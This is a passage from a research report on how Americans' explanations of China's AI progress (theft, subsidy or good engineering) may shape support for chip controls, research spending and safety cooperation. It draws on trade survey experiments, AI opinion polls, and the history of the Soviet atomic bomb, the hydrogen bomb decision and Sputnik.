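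Hard work did affect their judgement in the other cases. They thought an American surplus was fairer when American workers were more productive. They thought balanced trade was fairest when the two countries' workers were equally productive, and rated it about 0.3 points lower, on a scale from −2 to 2, when either country's workers were more productive. So merit seems to matter to people when their country is level or ahead, but not when it is behind.

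This suggests that the cause of China's progress matters more to Americans now, while their companies still lead, than it would after China had overtaken them. Officials who hope that respect for Chinese engineering will lead Americans to favour their own effort over denial may have limited time for that to work, and for some people it may already be too late. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, just a forecast of being overtaken made Americans less willing to sign a trade agreement, so people may react to an expected loss of first place much as they would to a real one.

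The productivity result has a weakness, however. The text reported the deficit and the workers' productivity as separate facts without claiming that one caused the other, so some readers may not have connected them. A story that explained how a rival's better methods led to its success would be a fairer test of whether people accept success that a rival has earned.

Another experiment, with 1,733 Americans in August 2018, early in the trade war, looked at gains instead of concessions. Some participants read that lifting limits on Chinese imports would benefit both countries' citizens. Support fell by 0.71 points, on a scale from 0 to 6, if they also read that the Chinese would benefit much more. When the text didn't name the country, support fell by 0.29 points, which might have been due to chance. People objected to the larger gain even though the text didn't explain it, and they seem to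 have objected more because it was China's.

Other participants in the same experiment read about new import limits that would help Americans and harm foreigners. Support fell when they also read that the harm would be much larger than the American gain, by 0.80 points when the country was unnamed and by 0.57 when it was China. Many said they did not want to make other people suffer. An AI policy that helped America a little and harmed ordinary Chinese people a lot might therefore meet some resistance, even among people who dislike a rival catching up.

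Believing that a rival is catching up through theft could weaken that resistance. The factory experiment suggests that people withhold help from those they blame for a problem, and they may withhold sympathy too. If so, since losing ground already makes people want to hold the rival back, the main effect of the theft explanation would be to remove a reason not to act on that wish. None of the experiments tests this, but it would explain how both findings could be true.

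Political leaders seem to understand that it is easier to complain about a loss when the other side has done something wrong. Brutger and Rathbun searched American presidents' public statements since 1948 for the phrase "fair trade" and found 96 uses specific enough to classify. In 88 of them, the president complained about other countries' unequal treatment of American goods, such as closed markets or subsidies. The president objected to the trade balance alone in only three. If voters dislike losing ground whatever the cause, a president who wants to act on that dislike has a motive to blame theft or subsidy.

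Brutger and Rathbun considered varying foreign subsidies in their second experiment, but chose worker productivity because people would find it more intuitive. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how Americans would react to a rival that had advanced with state money.

### Broken promises and fear of war

Schweinberger (2022), in *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes*, tested accusations that politicians were making during the trade war between the United States and China. He surveyed 4,181 people in the two countries in November 2020. Each person read about a possible trade agreement with an ally, an adversary, an unspecified country, or the other side in the trade war, identified by name. In some versions the partner had kept its past trade promises, in others it had broken them, and the rest gave no information about its record.

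Broken promises reduced support in both countries by more than kept promises raised it. They also made the partner seem less trustworthy. When Americans had read nothing about past conduct, their average support was about 1.6 for an ally and 1.1 for China, on a scale from −3 to 3. After they read about broken promises, it was about 0.4 for an ally and −0.1 for China. Reading about broken promises therefore lowered support by about 1.2 points for both an ally and China, more than twice the gap of about 0.5 points between them.

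Schweinberger then asked people to choose between two proposed agreements whose features varied at random. A feature with no effect would leave a proposal with a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. For Americans, a record of broken trade promises lowered that chance to about 44 per cent, and a record of kept ones raised it to about 58 per cent. Broken promises on military matters or human rights each lowered it to about 45 per cent, while conduct on the environment and culture had no clear effect.

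Distrust can spread from one subject to another, so the theft explanation could harm safety cooperation. Someone who has just read that Chinese companies copy American models may doubt a Chinese promise to test AI models. But the experiment examined distrust spreading in the other direction, from military and other conduct to trade, and it concerned governments breaking their word. It is unclear whether people treat copying by a company as a broken promise by its government.

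According to Bulman (2022), in *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists?*, fear of China does not always strengthen support for economic conflict. When politicians talked to Americans about the trade war in 2018, they mostly complained that China traded unfairly. Later they spoke more of a security threat and a new Cold War. In an online survey of 1,015 people, those who blamed China's trade surplus on unfair competition were more likely to say they had supported the 2018 tariffs. Those who worried about war were more likely to say their support had since declined, and Bulman thinks they saw trade as a restraint on war.

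This is much weaker evidence than a survey experiment, because Bulman did not assign people to either story and asked them to remember what they had thought almost four years earlier. A second, nationally representative survey of 1,016 people found no clear link between blaming unfair competition and supporting the tariffs. Bulman randomized only whether people saw a statement that countries which trade more are less likely to fight. The statement reduced support for the tariffs, though not among people who already feared war, perhaps because they already believed the statement.

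An American who fears war with China may also have good reason to oppose tariffs on furniture but support controls on AI chips. Trade in general might keep the peace, but the chips could help China's armed forces, and an earlier experiment that Bulman describes found that people reject trade that makes an adversary militarily stronger. Opinions on the trade war are therefore a poor guide to opinions on AI.

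### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments compared people told that a rival had copied with people told that it had good engineers, and none measured views on chip controls, research spending or joint safety testing. They do show the basic way to test this directly, by giving random groups different explanations for the same Chinese model, and what could go wrong with such a test.

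Di Tella and Rodrik let respondents choose only one answer, so any rise in support for import limits had to lower support for another. An AI survey that offered a single choice between chip controls and research spending would make the two look like alternatives, even for people who wanted both. Asking people to rate each policy separately, as Chaudoin and Mangini did, avoids this and leaves room to ask about a hotline with Beijing.

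Readers also have to notice the explanation. At the end of the survey by Chaudoin and Mangini, only 63 per cent of participants could name the main cause of the layoffs, although 97 per cent knew which industry the article was about. If a third of readers forget whether a company copied or innovated, the experiment will understate how much the explanation matters to those who remember it. Researchers should also ask people beforehand what they think explains China's progress, since an article blaming theft can hardly change the minds of those who already blame it.

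The test would also need a large sample. Suppose 23 per cent of people who read about good engineers wanted tougher chip controls, compared with 29 per cent of those who read about theft. Di Tella and Rodrik found the same 6-point difference between France and Cambodia. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between shares p and q at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)² people, or about 830 in this case. If the true difference were 3 points, each group would need about 3,200.

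The most informative version of the experiment would also vary who is ahead. Some participants would read that American models still led by several months, and others that China had taken the lead. Within each group, the explanation for China's progress would vary. If Brutger and Rathbun's pattern holds, praise for Chinese engineers should make Americans less eager for denial policies while they believe they are leading, but make little difference once they believe they have lost the lead.

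## What polls show about AI, China and safety

Participants in survey experiments on China's progress in AI already have opinions about China and AI, and polls are the best record of those opinions. American pollsters have asked who leads in AI, how much the lead matters and what people would give up to keep it. The answers depend a good deal on how the questions are worded.

### Who is ahead, and how much it matters

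Americans are three times as likely to think China is ahead in AI as to think the United States is, although American models do better in tests. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36 per cent said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 per cent said the United States was. About equal was the answer of 18 per cent, and 33 per cent were not sure. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the United States was ahead (17 per cent against 9), but they also chose China more often.

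The belief that China rivals America in AI research is older than the recent Chinese models. For a 2019 GovAI report, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked some respondents to rate American AI research and others to rate Chinese research. Fifty-two per cent called China's "above average" or "best in the world", and 46 per cent said the same of America's, according to the report's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

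In the trade experiments, a rival's merit mattered little once a country was behind. A third of Americans think their country has lost the lead in AI, so praise for Chinese engineers may already do little to soften their views.

Two polls on the importance of US leadership in AI probably found about the same opinion, although their reported figures differ. Pew Research Center found that 43 per cent of Americans think it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. For *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND asked 2,000 adults much the same question in spring 2025, and 72 per cent answered 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND called this a "resounding yes", but a 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale. Pew's figure rises to 77 per cent if it includes the 34 per cent who said "somewhat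 important".

The lead also looks less important when people rate it beside other goals. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in September 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Labow (2026) adds in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

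### What people would give up to stay ahead

Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between speed and caution in AI development. Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Gallup, in a survey described in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall), presented slower development as a consequence of caution. Other pollsters mentioned China or a race between countries. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of this kind, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports one by the polling firm Change Research. TIME published an earlier one by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI.

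| Poll | Who ran or paid for it | Cautious option | Other option | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Make companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | Oppose this | 86% to 9% |
| Vigers and Lall | Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if it means fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
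| Balara, December 2025 | Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage potential risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Change Research | Stricter rules, even if they might cede the lead to China | Looser rules | Majority for stricter rules |
| TIME, June 2024 | AI Policy Institute | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Move as fast as possible to be first to extremely powerful AI | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans for caution |

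Some of these questions are worded in ways that favor caution. Someone who distrusts China could choose the AI Policy Institute's first option because it keeps dangerous tools away from foreign adversaries. Fox News set "potential risks" against a race, and hardly anyone opposes managing risks. The Change Research question is the hardest test of support for caution because it states plainly that the United States might lose its lead, and more respondents still chose caution.

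In a poll published by July 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people twice about the pace of AI development. At first, 66 per cent wanted policies that limit rapid development in the United States and 19 per cent wanted policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50 per cent wanted limits and 33 per cent wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. The project advises its readers that the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions.

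That shift could come from thinking about China or from the interview itself, because people who hear a threat and then get the same question again can guess which answer the interviewer hopes for. Separating the two would require a randomly chosen group that heard nothing about China. But the sponsor wanted to find support for speed and still found half the public against it, so the preference for caution is probably not just a result of question wording that favored it.

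These polls show little support for dropping safety limits to stay ahead, which is one kind of escalation. They do not measure support for safety cooperation with China, and a voter could want strict rules for American companies but no dealings with Beijing. Swartz also reports that in March 2025 a majority of voters wanted both stricter rules at home and policies to slow China's AI development.

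### Cutting China off and working with it

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) found that 68 per cent of Americans would ban US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) puts the figure at 7 in 10 the following May. In the Chicago Council's survey of 2,148 adults, 53 per cent also preferred "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China to limiting its power. The Council's two figures add up to 121 per cent, so at least 21 per cent of respondents must have wanted both cooperation and the ban.

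Party loyalty can change these views quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, support for the ban fell from 78 to 56 per cent among Democrats but stayed at about 83 per cent among Republicans. DeepSeek's release came between the two polls, and supporters of both parties heard about China's progress. The Chicago Council suggests that Democrats were reacting to Donald Trump's version of competition with China and to his tariffs. If so, many Democrats changed their minds about the ban for reasons unrelated to how China had advanced.

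Opinion is much harsher on whether China would keep its word. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI development, including 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats.

The question named the party instead of the country, which probably lowered trust. It concerned limits on development, which inspectors would find hardest to check, and the published result does not mention inspection. Zhang and Dafoe had asked how likely the United States and China were to be *able* to cooperate on particular AI problems. The average answer ranged from 40 per cent for preventing surveillance that violates privacy to 48 per cent for making AI systems share human values. People can think cooperation has nearly even odds and still not trust the other side to keep an agreement.

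If 74 per cent of Americans already expect China to cheat, a story about copying can persuade only the remaining quarter that it will. It could still make people angrier, or make them oppose measures that need little trust, such as a hotline, but the poll did not ask about those.

Poll questions about cooperating with unnamed countries or with allies are weaker evidence of views on China than they seem. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51 per cent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence. Vigers and Lall found that 42 per cent wanted to develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent with a few close allies and 14 per cent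 alone. Their poll did not offer working with a rival as an option. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works on American competitiveness in technology.

### Fear of China and trust in international bodies

RAND's spring 2025 survey makes it possible to compare people's fear of China with their views on who should control AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analyses a question that asked people whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a real option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

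Sargent and colleagues then estimated how each answer varied with people's other views, holding age, income and sex constant. People rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI. For each extra point, the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" were about 14 per cent higher, and the odds of choosing private firms about 11 per cent higher. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership were about 4 per cent lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership were 23 per cent higher for each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring AI.

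In this survey, support for international management was higher among respondents who worried more about AI itself, and it was not clearly lower among those who feared China. But these are correlations from one survey, and respondents may have thought of NATO more than China when they read "multinational partnership". The question was also about who should run the systems, not who should make the rules.

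In the same survey, people who said they knew more about AI placed more importance on American leadership, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that the worry comes from broader attitudes to China, so people may well distrust China before they have any explanation for its progress.

### Chinese and American views of international rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) gave the same survey to at least 2,000 people in each of seven countries, including China and the United States, in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents compared pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to governments or to technology companies, and worked at the national or the international level.

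Across all seven countries, proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first. International proposals also did better than national ones, but only by about 3 points. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers: Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

Americans were among those who most strongly favoured safety. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but so slightly that the result could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Yet support for regulating AI in general was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading countries are less willing to accept international rules because of their countries' competitive position, as researchers have found with trade and the environment.

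The Chinese result could also mean that respondents trust their own government more, or that they expect Western countries to write any international rules. It gives little support to the view that the Chinese public would welcome joint regulation if Washington offered it. But the proposals were not for an agreement between the United States and China, and the researchers did not mention hotlines. Across the seven countries combined, respondents favoured international rules most strongly for AI in warfare, where one country's mistakes can most easily hurt another.

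### The arms-race messages of 2019

Zhang and Dafoe's report also contains an experiment on whether messages about the race change opinion. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others also read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
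- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". They also said whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint research and common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

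On average, people agreed weakly with both the military statement and the cooperation statement. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so wanting more military AI barely predicted whether someone wanted cooperation. The messages had little effect, except that the article quoting Musk lowered agreement with the military statement by 27 per cent.

The exception is hard to interpret. The article with Hawking's words gave the same warning and did not have that effect, so the messenger may have mattered. The result may also be due to chance. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time even if no message had any effect. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the nationalist article may have had little to add.

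Zhang and Dafoe used the right method for finding a cause, but they varied what people heard about the race without varying the explanation for China's progress. Their survey also came years before ChatGPT, when few people had used such systems. The later polls are better on what Americans now think of AI, and Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is a stronger test of which rules people prefer, but neither replaces a test of messages about a rival.

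### The question about causes

None of these pollsters asked people why China is catching up. The closest is the advocacy group ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult ran in February 2025 with 2,076 registered voters. In response to a question that began "Given that China relies on high-end microchips designed in the U.S.", 73 per cent agreed with restricting chip sales and 10 per cent disagreed. Forty-eight per cent said President Biden had not done enough about "China's theft of and access to advanced U.S. technology".

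Both questions are worded as if China depends on American technology, and the second also presupposes theft. Respondents could not say that they doubted either. ARI did not ask a comparison group about chips without the opening clause, so its poll cannot show whether the clause raised support. When the Chicago Council asked about banning sensitive high-tech sales without any such clause, 68 per cent were in favour. This suggests that the clause did not add much, though the two polls differed in wording and sample.

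In the AI Policy Institute poll, a majority of voters worried about China stealing American companies' most powerful models. But someone can fear future theft and still credit China's progress so far to good engineering.

These polls don't show how many Americans hold the theft, subsidy or efficiency explanation, or whether those who blame theft are less willing to cooperate on safety. Even if a poll asked about both, a simple comparison could mislead. Suppose a poll of 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats finds that 70 of the Republicans and 30 of the Democrats blame theft. Suppose also, in line with the Fox News poll, that 40 per cent of Republicans and 60 per cent of Democrats want to coordinate AI rules with other countries, whether or not they blame theft. Of the 100 people who blame theft, 28 Republicans and 18 Democrats want to coordinate, or 46 per cent. Of the 100 who don't, 12 Republicans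 and 42 Democrats do, or 54 per cent. The 8-point gap could be mistaken for an effect of blaming theft, but in this example it comes entirely from the difference between the parties.

Comparing people within each party would remove that error, but not the effect of a general distrust of China. Even a simple poll would show how many people are open to each explanation, and it would not be hard to run, because RAND's survey panel accepts questions from outside researchers.

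## The Soviet atomic bomb and Sputnik

Polls record what people say they want, which may differ from what a government does when a rival catches up. The Soviet Union surprised the United States with an atomic bomb in August 1949 and with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Many Americans blamed spies for the bomb, while most came to credit Soviet science and schooling for the satellite. If the experiments on envy are a good guide, the bomb should have led mainly to denial and punishment, and Sputnik mainly to greater American effort.

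### Spies and secrecy in 1946

Americans began to worry about atomic spies while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and in March British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic project. May told the court that scientists, like doctors, should share their knowledge, according to Stars and Stripes (1950).

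Congress was then writing a law on atomic energy. After the spy news, senators rewrote the "Dissemination of Information" section of Senator Brien McMahon's bill as "Control of Information". The Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed that August, made nearly all knowledge about atomic weapons secret by default and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States. It also ended most sharing of this knowledge with Britain and Canada, although both had helped build the bomb.

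Here the belief in theft came before the denial. But the army had wanted strict secrecy before anyone heard of the spy ring, so the news probably strengthened its side of an existing argument. The Act came too late to protect the bomb's design, which Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had already given to the Soviet Union. He went on passing information until 1948. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a debate among historians about Michael Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, gives these dates.

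A rival can learn something from secrecy. During the war, American and British physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission to avoid helping Germany. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed the silence, concluded that others were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Later Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, asked for eight tons each of uranium oxide and uranium salts through America's wartime aid programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, feared that refusing would reveal the project. He sent half a ton of salts, which helped Kurchatov's experiments.

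Washington also offered in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The historian Barton Bernstein thinks the plan was basically unacceptable to the Soviets. It called for early inspections, so they would have had to give up their secrecy first and trust the United States to share its knowledge later. The Soviets, who were behind, had as much reason to fear being cheated as the Americans did.

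### How much time the spies saved

American plans depended on how long the nuclear monopoly would last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes the guesses of planners and pundits, which ranged from two years to 40 years or never. Groves settled on 20 years. The Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American one, and Carnegie Council (2010) calls it a profound shock to the West. An American weather plane detected radioactive traces on 3 September, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

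The spies clearly helped. According to Schweber and Wellerstein, the spies' most valuable contribution was a warning that the simplest design, which fires one piece of material into another with a gun, would fizzle with plutonium. The first Soviet bomb then used the American alternative. But Kurchatov and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, worried that the Americans might have planted the information, so separate teams had to check it. Kurchatov also couldn't tell his colleagues about the spies. According to the historian David Holloway (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995), he instead suggested promising lines of research at meetings, and other physicists pursued them independently.

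Most historians, including Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is the standard history, think spying saved the Soviets about one to two years. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives the same range. People at the time made similar guesses. Earl Long, a chemist who had worked with Fuchs, said in February 1950 that Fuchs knew enough to advance the Soviet timetable by a year (*Official U.S. Discussions* (1950), in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper). All these estimates require guessing what the Soviets would have done without the spies, which Gordin avoids.

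Spying could explain more of the CIA's surprise at the Soviet bomb than of Groves's. Groves's forecast was wrong by 16 years, and if spying saved the Soviets two years, that accounts for only an eighth of his error. Bernstein thinks Groves overlooked how good Soviet physicists and mathematicians were. Gordin thinks that Groves, an engineer, considered pure science unimportant next to industry. The CIA was still predicting in September 1949 that the Soviets could not have a bomb before 1951, and spying could account for that whole error.

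The subsidy explanation fits as well. The New York Review of Books reports that Stalin ordered a crash programme right after Hiroshima and gave Kurchatov anything he asked for. The Soviet bomb was therefore a copied design that capable scientists built with almost unlimited state support. By the definitions used for AI, theft explains the first bomb's design well but does not explain the programme's speed well.

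### The argument over the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which scientists then called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse. Adding fuel makes it more powerful, up to the largest size that can be delivered. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), American physicists had discussed the idea since 1942, but it became a major issue for them only after the Soviet test.

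The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October that none of the members present would endorse one. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. But they considered the hydrogen bomb a means of killing civilians on a vast scale, and they didn't think building it would deter the Soviets from doing the same. They thought the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals if the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb.

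The advisers still supported other American weapons work. The same report recommended studying how to produce more material for atomic bombs and intensifying work on battlefield weapons. Six members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the Super. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought countries could check the pledge without inspectors because they could probably detect a test from outside, as American planes had just done with the Soviet test.

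The Commission itself split. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, a November memorandum to Truman, the Commission's chairman, Lilienthal (1949), and two colleagues advised against developing the hydrogen bomb for the time being. One of the two, Henry Smyth, thought the Soviet success had made the 1946 control plan outdated and wanted new negotiations. The other two commissioners, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, proposed approaching Moscow secretly about controls and building the bomb if that failed. So the Soviet success led even supporters of the bomb to suggest talks.

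Neither the advisers' report nor the Commission's memorandum mentions spies. The commissioners told Truman that the Russians knew the ideas behind the Super and could probably build one about as quickly as the United States could. Supporters of the Super also assumed that the Soviets could build it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote on 23 November that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be "intolerable". Two days later Strauss sent Truman a separate letter (Atomic Archive, *Letter to President Harry S Truman*) that credited the Soviets with technical competence and argued that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds. Strauss thus held something close to an efficiency explanation, took a very dark view of Soviet aims, and wanted to race.

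Oppenheimer and another adviser, James Conant, moved the other way. Galison and Bernstein found that both had endorsed work on the Super from early 1947, despite some doubts, but turned against it shortly after the Soviet test. People who judged the rival capable could still disagree about what the United States should do.

The debate over the hydrogen bomb became public when Senator Edwin Johnson revealed it on television while complaining that scientists tell everything they know, as *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (2021) describes. By January 1950 the press was covering the new weapon at length. Truman complained that the military was "blitzing" him into it, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests he had little doubt about the decision.

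### Did the theft come first?

Fuchs's confession is the obvious candidate for a theft that caused an escalation, and the dates allow a rough test.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests an atomic bomb |
| 30 October | The scientific advisers oppose a crash programme |
| 23–25 November | The Joint Chiefs and Strauss make the case for the hydrogen bomb |
| 27 January 1950 | Fuchs signs a confession in London |
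| 31 January | Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will continue |
| 2 February | British police arrest Fuchs |
| Early March | Truman secretly orders an all-out programme |
| 25 June | The Korean War begins |

The Soviet test started the debate over the hydrogen bomb, and the main advocates had made their case two months before Fuchs confessed. News of the theft can have influenced at most Truman's final decision. Coffey, in *Building the hydrogen bomb*, writes that Truman had learned of the confession a few days before he met his advisers on 31 January, and that the meeting lasted seven minutes because he had already decided. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* reports that the advisers discussed Fuchs that day. Neither cites a record made at the time, and Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, leave open whether the confession affected the decision. The FBI had suspected Fuchs since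 the previous September, so a few insiders may have had theft in mind earlier.

Truman also had other reasons to act. York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* lists the shocks of those years, including a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and the communist victory in China. These would probably have made him feel pressed to act even if the Soviets had built their bomb entirely by themselves.

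The January decision was also more limited than it sounded. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman told the Commission to "continue its work" until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In his letter to Lilienthal (1950), he asked only whether the weapon was feasible and left the Commission and the Defense Department to work out the scale and pace.

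The case that the theft explanation affected US policy is much stronger for Truman's March order on the hydrogen bomb. Within days of Fuchs's arrest, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told senators that Fuchs had information about the weapon, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. On 16 February General Herbert Loper, a Pentagon atomic specialist, argued that the Soviets might already be producing hydrogen bombs. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson sent Loper's argument to Truman and asked for an all-out effort, and Truman agreed within weeks. Hirsch and Mathews conclude that the Fuchs case definitely influenced this order. Some decision about the scale of the work was due anyway, so the theft explanation probably made the programme larger or faster but did not create it.

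Theft usually makes a rival look less able, but in 1950 officials feared that Fuchs had put the Soviets ahead by giving them plans for a weapon that the United States had not yet built.

This fear was mistaken. In the design that Fuchs knew, an atomic bomb would heat part of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and fusion would spread through the rest. Within a year of Truman's decision, calculations had shown that the fuel would lose heat faster than fusion produced it. Igniting the fuel would also take huge amounts of tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a workable design only in early 1951, when they thought of using an atomic bomb to compress the fuel.

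Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wrote in 1952 that the Soviets would have wasted their effort if they had followed Fuchs's information. Hirsch and Mathews suspect that by hurrying, the Americans gave away more than Fuchs had, because the fallout from their first full test, in November 1952, carried signs that the fuel had been compressed. Bethe thought Soviet scientists could have interpreted these signs. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, later denied that they could do so at the time.

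The theft explanation had clearer effects on allies and American scientists, who bore much of the denial and punishment that followed. Britain and the United States had been negotiating to renew the atomic cooperation that the 1946 Act had cut off, but the talks collapsed after Fuchs, a member of the British programme, was exposed as a spy. Later the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

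Most of the build-up that followed had another cause. On 31 January, before the arrest, Truman ordered a review of American strategy in light of Soviet bombs. The review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. Bernstein stresses that its call for a much larger defence budget became policy only with the Korean War. The United States had about 170 atomic bombs in 1949, 435 in 1951 and 830 in 1952.

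The proposals for talks came to nothing. *The H-Bomb Crisis* (Federation of American Scientists, 1950) reported that on 9 February, a week after the arrest, Truman saw no need for a new approach to Moscow or for changes to the 1946 control plan. But he had already passed over a joint pledge when he announced his decision in January, and negotiations had been stuck for years. The theft may have made his refusal easier to defend.

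### Explaining a Soviet first

Soviet engineers launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957 with a rocket they had tested as an intercontinental missile that August. A country that could put a satellite into orbit could probably send a warhead to America.

A few days after the Sputnik launch, President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters that the Russians had captured the German scientists from Peenemünde, the Nazi rocket centre. This version of the theft explanation was mostly wrong, and the accusation also applied to the United States. Wernher von Braun and most of the senior Germans had gone there and were building rockets for the American army. The Soviets had taken other German specialists in 1946 and had learned from German rockets, but Sergei Korolev's team designed the Sputnik rocket largely without the specialists' help.

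Some Americans suspected that spying explained Sputnik, but this was a less believable explanation than it had been for the atomic bomb in 1949. The United States had not yet launched a satellite for the Soviets to copy, and no spy like Fuchs confessed. Spies could have helped with parts of a rocket, but that would not easily explain why the Soviets were first.

Attention moved to Soviet schools. A federal report that November described how much mathematics and science Soviet pupils had to study, and *Life* magazine ran a series on the "crisis in education" the following spring. Eisenhower warned on television that the Soviet Union was training more scientists and engineers. This explanation attributed Soviet progress mostly to efficiency but partly to subsidy, since the Soviet state paid for the schools and decided what they taught.

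### Schools, rockets and a gap that did not exist

The United States responded mostly by increasing its own effort, as one would expect from the experiments on envy. In February 1958 the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund ambitious research. Congress created the civilian space agency NASA in July. In September Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly a billion dollars over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, rose from 40 million to 134 million dollars in a year.

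The education act is the strongest evidence that the explanation for Sputnik mattered, because its contents closely matched the belief that American schools had fallen behind. Congress would hardly have paid for language teachers if it had credited Sputnik to captured German scientists. But supporters of federal money for schools had been trying for years to get a bill through Congress, and Sputnik gave them an argument that their opponents found hard to resist. They had a motive to blame schools, much as advocates of secrecy had a motive to blame spies. Suspicion also persisted, and students who wanted a loan under the act had to swear that they did not support groups seeking to overthrow the government.

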